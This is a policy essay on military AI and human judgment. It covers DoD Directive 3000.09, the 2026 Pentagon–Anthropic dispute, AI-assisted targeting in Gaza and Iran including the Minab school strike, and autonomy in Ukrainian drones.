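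In Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force instead describes its goal as an AI staff officer that drafts plans and makes recommendations, not a commander that orders the use of lethal force. That leaves formal authority with humans, but Sparrow and Henschke worry about who is in charge in practice. A battle manager who has three minutes, 300 options and little knowledge of half the weapons involved has formal authority but little practical control.

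Their claim about trust is more open to doubt. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a pilot, convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him, switched it off before it could help. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment also often rejected good advice. But Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic and came to trust the software during the experiment, so people may distrust a tool only while it is new. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions, which suggests that the Air Force sees too little trust as a problem to solve.

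Scharre argues for centaurs because software copes badly with unexpected situations and moral judgments. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes the judgment easy. They argue that in some areas every enemy submarine or tank is a legitimate target, and existing software can tell them from civilian objects. Their argument is reasonable for submarines in a closed patrol area, but it would not have applied over the Persian Gulf in 1988, where the hard part was telling an airliner from a fighter.

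The argument also fits air combat less well than land combat, as Sparrow and Henschke partly recognise. Flying is a physical task that machines already do well, so an air force that can automate the battle manager may be able to automate the pilot too. It would then be an autonomous force with people maintaining the aircraft, rather than a centaur or a minotaur.

Even if minotaurs fight better, it may be wrong to let a machine send people to their deaths. One objection, drawn from Immanuel Kant, is that people must never be treated merely as tools, and a machine cannot respect a soldier as a person. Another, from the republican tradition in political philosophy, is that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power. A machine's power over soldiers seems arbitrary because the machine cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons. Sparrow and Henschke take both objections seriously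 but reply that human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. This reply is only partly convincing, since a soldier who agreed to obey officers may not have agreed to obey software. Sparrow and Henschke also acknowledge that bereaved parents will want to know whom to blame, and they expect the law to assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command.

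Sparrow and Henschke concede that the contrast is overdrawn, because whether a human or an AI is in charge depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. An AI squad leader might report to a human officer, and an AI general to elected politicians. A fighter pilot could take directions from a system like Starsage while commanding drones.

Critics of minotaur teams, in which software directs people, tend to overlook that the pilot of a crewed fighter can still refuse to fire. But she needs some independent way to check what the software has told her. In the August 2025 test, the pilots asked the software, Starsage, what was in the sky.

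## United States policy on human judgment in weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons, so it does not apply to Starsage and the DASH planning tools, which don't fire anything. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

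The directive is an instruction from the department to its own people, not a law passed by Congress, and it does not bind other agencies. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and unguided munitions.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can find possible targets, track them, identify them, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as an operator has picked the target or a "specific target group". The 2012 version did not define that phrase. Under the 2023 version, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Without the definition, an officer could have sent a drone to look for T-72s and claimed to have selected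 its targets.

A missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. Such procedures are a weak safeguard in busy airspace, as the loss of Nathan White's F/A-18 showed.

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and it counts as operator-supervised if its operator can stop it in time. The directive sets no minimum for that time, so a gun whose operator has four seconds to stop it might qualify.

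### What the standard requires

Weapons in all these classes must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Manual control is not required, so the weapon may then operate on its own. Under this reading, an Aegis captain who approves a firing rule has exercised human judgment over a missile that the computer launches under that rule hours later.

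The directive also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time that its commander intended and, since 2023, within the intended area. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for input. Its controls must make clear what the operator does, what the machine does, and how to switch functions on and off.

The services must also certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do. That rule dates from 2012, but Hawley still described Patriot training as inadequate in 2017.

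The 2012 version said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The 2023 version uses the phrase "sufficient confidence" instead. This standard is lower but more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war.

### One drone through the senior review

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles for up to 40 minutes over an area ten kilometres on each side, looks for one model of mobile radar, and dives on any it finds. The operator chooses the area and the radar model. Choosing a model does not count as choosing a specific target group, so the drone selects its own targets and counts as autonomous.

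Three officials must approve the drone before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have to verify that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgment, so they would presumably ask who sets the area where the drone operates and what that person knows about the ground there. The drone needs a timer and a boundary it cannot cross. The Army must account for risks to anything that is not a target. The drone may be unable to distinguish a radar parked beside a hospital from one in an empty field, so the Army might forbid its use near towns. The officials also check for protection against failures and tampering, a test plan, a plan for following the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

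Testing has to be realistic and assume an enemy who adapts. For this drone, testers might set out decoys, jam its navigation and park a civilian weather radar inside the box. They must look for unexpected behaviour and show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves.

The drone then needs a second approval before any unit can use it in operations. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the Army must show test results, trained operators, a finished legal review and a way to monitor changes that could cause failures. If the Army later wants to add missile launchers to the target list, or to use the drone in a city after testing it in a desert, it probably has to go through both reviews again. The rule applies to changes that "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, and that phrase is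 somewhat open to interpretation.

The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires a legal review whenever the services buy or modify such weapons.

Fairly small changes to the drone would take it out of the senior review altogether:

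| Version of the drone | Class | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks one radar and the drone dives on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone picks radars in the box | Autonomous | Yes |
| The operator picks the radar, but the drone picks its own if the link fails | Autonomous in one mode | Yes |
| The drone finds radars and only jams them | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |
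| The drone rams other drones attacking a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
| The drone does the same for an uncrewed boat on deployment | Operator-supervised | No, but yes under the 2012 version |

The top row also covers a Collaborative Combat Aircraft whose pilot picks every target. The same aircraft needs the review if it has a mode in which it picks its own targets. The 2012 version addressed lost links more directly, requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to choose new targets when the link is lost.

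Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules and the human judgment standard. Defensive weapons are exempt only when used against "materiel", meaning equipment, whereas the 2012 version ruled out selecting humans as targets. But equipment often has people in it, including the aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode appears to fit the exemption.

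The exemption for defending uncrewed boats and vehicles is harder to justify. There is good reason to let a machine fire quickly when a base is under missile attack, because people will die if it doesn't, but an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to save. The exemption for bases and crewed ships also requires that the weapon be intercepting a sudden or overwhelming attack, and this one does not. As armed forces buy more uncrewed vessels, the exemption for defending them could cover a lot of weapons.

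### Dropping the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither version of the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 text. Officials such as Colonel Pelini have often given the opposite impression. In descriptions of the Air Force's robot wingmen, a person will approve each attack, but the directive would not prevent the Air Force from dropping that approval step if the reviewing officials agreed.

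Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements for weapons but does not prohibit any particular one. Former officials who would drop terms like "human in the loop" argue much as DiNapoli does. If the only requirement were that a person approve each shot, a rushed approval would meet it, but a captain who had spent weeks testing a firing rule and did not approve each shot would violate it.

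Critics reply that "appropriate" can mean almost anything. The Pentagon could call it appropriate for an operator to study each target for ten minutes, or for a commander to activate a thousand drones and leave them unsupervised. Defenders of the wording answer that no single level of judgment suits both a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts trucks.

Flexibility is a fair reason not to require a fixed number of seconds or keystrokes. Courts give vague standards such as "reasonable care" more meaning as they decide cases and publish their decisions. But a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't learn which levels of judgment officials have accepted. Human Rights Watch asked the department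 to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. These changes would do more to clarify what "appropriate" means than bringing back the loop terms. "Meaningful human control", which many other governments prefer, has no agreed definition either.

Congress gets more information than the public. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defence secretary must report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also has a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

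The directive requires weapons that use AI to comply with the department's AI principles. But a congressional watchdog reported in October that AI weapons and other projects do not always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the government does. The Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

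Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic had asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and Pentagon officials worried that the company might try to restrict uses it disliked. The military had reportedly used Claude in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

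On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because his department had relied on two separate legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

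The September ruling lets the Pentagon go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The majority reasoned that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

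The dispute over weapons concerned future use. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any similar model, in an autonomous weapon. Any such weapon would have to meet the directive's testing rules and, unless exempt, pass the senior review. Those procedures should screen out an unreliable model, so a supplier's ban adds protection only if the procedures might fail or change. Both are possible, and a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" has no guarantee that the directive, which is department policy, will stay the same.

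The Pentagon is also right that, however reliable Claude is, a commander can't plan an operation around software that its maker might alter halfway through. But refusing in advance to supply a model for one purpose is different from disabling it during a war. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear such interference, while the California judge saw no meaningful threat to national security.

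### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The headline *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) suggests that parts of it respond to the quarrel. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but allows waivers of up to a year.

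The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. For comparison with the 90-day deadline, Breaking Defense was reporting details of the last revision in May 2022, eight months before Hicks approved it.

The memorandum does not make clear whether the new directive should be looser. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but never mentions human judgment over the use of force. Respect for the chain of command protects strategic intent but not a human role in the lethal decision. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, and fixing the software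 after a bad strike might count.

The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the White House framework that kept a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear weapons. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that weakening the reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the 90-day period raised serious doubts about whether anyone had studied those risks (Gallego, 2026). He also argued that American forces could lose access to the allied airfields and airspace they depend on. An enemy who learned to fool a hastily fielded weapon could cause an accident on an ally's soil, and the ally might then restrict or expel American forces. He asked,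 among other things, whether the department had assessed this danger, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

Gallego objected to a revision that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen, and the memorandum does not order weaker testing. But his worry about haste is reasonable, because the testing rules are the part of the directive most likely to catch a profile as broad as the one that matched the Tornado, and they also take the most time.

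The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

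Analysts disagree about how much the revision should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat a software-run kill chain as a weapon system. Depending on the wording, that could bring planning tools like those in DASH under the directive. This would close a gap, since such tools can strongly influence a commander's choice, but it could also send much ordinary office software to senior officials for review.

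### Human judgment in the defence bill

In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The bill calls for human judgment but does not specify what that judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

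Writing an undefined phrase into law would not clarify it, but it would stop a defence secretary from deleting it. Incident reports could do more, because Congress could use them to examine whether the level of human judgment was appropriate in actual cases.

Other proposals go further in places. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Coons and Reed, combines a policy of "maximizing autonomy" with requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. Senator Gillibrand's 2026 bill has a category of "high-consequence" AI that can include autonomous weapons, intelligence support for lethal targeting, and decision aids in fast-moving operations. S. 4697, one of this year's bills, refers to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy as it stood on 1 January 2025, so later edits to the strategy would not change the law's meaning.

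A House subcommittee has proposed controls on AI that influences decisions about force, including software for planning, developing targets and recommending engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Both chambers must approve the Senate committee's provisions and the president must sign them before they become law. Presidents signed the last three annual defence acts in the second half of December, so Congress has probably not finished this one. Until a provision like these becomes law, the defence secretary can rewrite the human judgment standard and wait up to a month to inform Congress.

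## AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

Like the DASH planning tools, the software that American forces used to find and rank targets in Iran in 2026 falls outside Directive 3000.09 because it only proposes targets. On paper, a person approves each one before a crew attacks it with an ordinary bomb or missile. This is level 2 or 3 on Sharkey's scale, where a human chooses from a program's list or approves its selection. The main worry is that people will approve targets faster than they can judge them.

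### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army used software of this kind in Gaza after October 2023. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes a system of the same name that marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings to bomb. It generates these targets "almost automatically", according to an earlier +972 report summarised by The Conversation. A third, Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list returns home, often to his family.

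The account of Lavender rests on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). They told +972 Magazine that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. They said the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why it had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. They also said the army knew from a sample that about one in ten identifications was wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

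If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list, and the check could not have found most of them. Confirming that a target is a man removes any women marked by mistake, but it does not show whether he belongs to Hamas. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, or one working day for 30 officers.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. The military said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

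Both sides agree that the army consulted Lavender when choosing targets, but they disagree about how. The figures of 37,000, one in ten and 20 seconds all come from anonymous officers, and the army has not published records that would confirm or refute them. The accounts of six officers with direct knowledge are substantial evidence that units treated the lists roughly as described. The 20-second figure is less well supported because it is one officer's estimate of his or her own habit. The military's reply describes what the rules require, and officers under pressure may not have followed them.

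The testimony also seems to conflict with the experiments in which Israeli military personnel distrusted an AI targeting aid. But the participants in those experiments were free to reject its advice, while officers whose superiors had already approved the whole list had much less reason to question one name on it.

### What Maven does at each step

The American system in Iran was Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017. Analysts then had far more drone video than they could watch, and they carried information by hand between systems that couldn't exchange data. The table follows the description in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

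| Step in the kill chain | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Draws a yellow box around possible targets in satellite images or drone video | Check the labels |
| Identify | Puts video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, with language models to answer questions about them | Decide what the object is |
| Track | Keeps a live picture that all users share | Watch for changes |
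| Decide | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose one and approve the strike |
| Attack | Passes on the order | Give the order and carry it out |
| Assess | Shows surveillance of the target after the strike | Judge the result |

How much of the attack step people carry out depends partly on how the software is configured. According to Janes, Palantir says parts of its software can be automated so that an operator approves a target and the system completes the remaining steps linking sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet.

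Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then, but an analyst who accepts its labels without checking them is taking a considerable risk.

Fixed targets such as buildings usually go through a different process, which a former senior defence official describes in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Specialists designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with layers of oversight. The entry may then go unreviewed until planners consider a strike. The planners generate target lists from the database in Maven, sometimes with AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude, and can reorder them by distance or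 by the probability of destroying the target. The first two steps in the table may therefore have been completed ten years before the software speeds up the rest.

### A target every 86 seconds

CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of at least one target about every 86 seconds, and CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before. Palantir's chief technology officer told Fox News there were 2,000 strikes in 48 hours, which is the same rate. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000, or about one every three minutes.

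This does not mean that anyone had 86 seconds to decide. Many teams work in parallel, and they can start before the first missile flies:

*time per target = number of teams × time available ÷ number of targets*

The numbers of teams below are invented, and each team works without a break.

| Teams | Review only on the day (24 hours) | Review from a day earlier (48 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
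| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The right-hand column is probably closer to what happened with fixed targets. Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers normally check such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that military lawyers had examined the target list as it grew over decades. The time available for a decision can also differ greatly from the average. A missile launcher that may drive away needs a decision in minutes, while a headquarters can wait. It is also unclear whether a naval base with ten buildings counts as one target or ten.

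The number of people matters more than the interval. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each cell had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, 2,000 people could give each target 48 hours of work, while 20 people could give it 29 minutes.

However, analysis took up little of those 48 hours. Drew Cukor, a former head of Project Maven, recalls that before such software people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Three per cent of 48 hours is 86 minutes. Even if Maven did all the gathering, the smaller cell would have a third as much time to analyse each target as the larger one had. Cukor's percentages are only an impression, and Central Command, which runs the war, surely had more than 20 people on the job. Still, CSIS's statement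 that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour is true if commanders give the time it saves to analysts, but not if they use it to cut staff or strike more targets.

A high rate of strikes is also a poor measure of whether a war is going well. O'Connor recounts that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven ranks targets by distance and fuel, and it can help an officer decide how to hit a building. It doesn't address the strategic question of whether hitting another thousand buildings would end the war.

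### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck in rapid succession, with between 170 and 264 pupils present. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

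The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The school later had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. American records still labelled it a military target. On 11 March the newspaper reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

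At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. Officials later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. In a July letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why a school had stayed on the list for years after the analyst's warning.

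There were also more general warnings, much closer to the strike. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report by Cohen, cites three anonymous sources who said that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

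American doctrine included an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began formal vetting. Re-checking the targets might have delayed the war by days, and the attackers chose when it began. To take an invented example, 200 analysts dividing up 1,000 targets and spending two hours on each would finish in ten hours, though the full list was probably longer.

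The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The Pentagon has released almost nothing about the strike. Central Command received the investigators' findings in April. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump, asked that month whether he would release them, said he would have to speak to the generals and doubted there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 26 November.

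The delay may have affected operations as well as accountability. Cohen's sources said that Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. Nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence about a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the failures went back years and needed more study. Even if both claims are true, a force that keeps its findings from the people choosing the next targets is not learning, which is one of a supervisor's five tasks in Sheridan's theory.

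### Why nobody caught the mistake

Every detailed account of the strike includes the old intelligence. The disagreement is over why it survived until 28 February.

Albergotti blames people, writing that analysts had prepared the base as a target long before and that the military now uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. O'Connor, however, summarises press reports in which US officials cited over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that clears the language model and attributes the error to an old database entry combined with a software-driven process too fast for anyone to verify the entry.

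Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Reports conflict on what Claude did. The Decoder cites earlier reporting that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

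The Pentagon's own records could probably settle much of this:

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence alone | Reviewers checked the entry properly, and nothing they could see cast doubt on it | A warning was on their screens, or they never opened a recent image |
| Ignored warnings | An officer saw an alert that covered this target and overrode it | The alert never reached anyone who could act on it |
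| Reliance on AI | Software put the school on the day's list or moved it up, and reviewers approved it because of that | Planners had chosen the site by hand and reviewed it as they would have without Maven |

More than one explanation in the table could be right. On the public evidence, the intelligence was almost certainly old. The claim that warnings were ignored rests on anonymous sources, but they are specific about what happened and why. There is little evidence that anyone approved the school as a target because software recommended it. If CNN's sources are right, the databases contained a warning and commanders went ahead anyway, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

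A broader version of the AI explanation is harder to dismiss. When software can plan 1,000 strikes for one day, checking the intelligence becomes the slowest step, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted to skip it. But commanders made this kind of mistake before such software existed. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Lawfare argues that AI makes errors from bad data happen faster and more often. A fair test would be to re-examine all the buildings struck in the first days and count how many others had changed use. One error in 1,000 would look like the old problem occurring in an unlucky place, while twenty would suggest that the pace had overwhelmed the checks.

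Better software might also have saved the school. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed it, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Programs that compare old and new satellite images already exist, but reviewers commonly use them only after noticing something odd. Running the comparison on every target would mean it no longer depended on a reviewer's suspicion. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

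### When an approval counts

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

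Information helps a reviewer check a recommendation only if it comes from a different source. Officials reviewed the school at Minab several times. If three reviewers each independently miss one bad target in ten, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But if all three read the same old database entry, the second and third reviews add almost nothing, because they will miss the same mistakes as the first. The Patriot batteries that may have picked up the same interference in 2003 had this problem too. To check the Minab target, a reviewer at Central Command needed a recent photograph of the building or the analyst's note from 2019.

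How long an approver needs depends on what there is to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. The proposal covers weapons, not target lists, but judging by the testimony from Gaza, such a minimum would achieve little for a list. The officer there took four times as long and could confirm only that the target was a man. Comparing two satellite images of a building might take several minutes, and finding out who lives in it could take days. A rule listing the checks an approver must complete would be more useful than a minimum time.

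An approver must also be able to refuse. In Gaza, if the officers' account is right, the army had approved the lists in advance, so officers could accept a name without explanation but presumably had to explain rejecting one. In the American case, the analyst who spotted the change at Minab could record a doubt but apparently could not take the building off the list. In his letter, Kaine asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns and what happens to a target after someone raises one. Suspending the target until someone resolved the doubt would put the burden on whoever wanted to strike it.

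As with the DASH tools, counting rejections would help show whether reviewers exercise judgment. If one target in ten is wrong, careful reviewers should reject about ten in every hundred. If they reject only one, they have approved at least nine wrong targets. In a real war nobody knows the error rate at the time, but in training a force could add known schools and clinics to the target lists and count how many the reviewers reject.

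## Drones in Ukraine that lose contact with their operators

Drone pilots in Ukraine may lose control of their weapons because the radio link often fails in the last seconds of an attack. This can happen even when they have plenty of time and information, unlike the people approving targets in Gaza and Iran, who were short of one or the other.

Most small attack drones in this war send live video to a pilot, who uses it to steer. Jammers drown out the signal with radio noise. Hills and buildings also block it, as does the curve of the earth when the drone is low and far away. CSIS points out that most of these drones fall or drift off course when they lose the signal.

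Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses its link 300 metres from a truck, which is driving across its path at 10 metres a second. By the time the drone has covered the distance, 15 seconds later, the truck has moved 150 metres and the drone misses. If the pilot has marked the truck beforehand and software can follow it, the drone hits the truck. But if a bus pulls up beside the truck after the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack and may not even know the bus is there.

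Some drones stay connected to their pilots through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Jammers can't affect the fibre, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes these simpler drones as dominating the battlefield while commanders waited for AI guidance to improve. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

### Four kinds of autonomy

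Ukrainian companies develop guidance software that fits many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Two drones that look identical may therefore differ in what they can do without an operator.

| Function | What the human decides | What the software does | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance onto a chosen target | Which object to hit | Follows it and steers into it | Widespread |
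| Navigation without satellite signals | The route and destination | Works out where the drone is | Growing on both sides |
| Target search within an area | The area and the types of target | Finds and picks a target | Mostly experimental |
| Interception of other drones | Usually which drone to attack | Pursues and hits it | Widespread, though automation varies |

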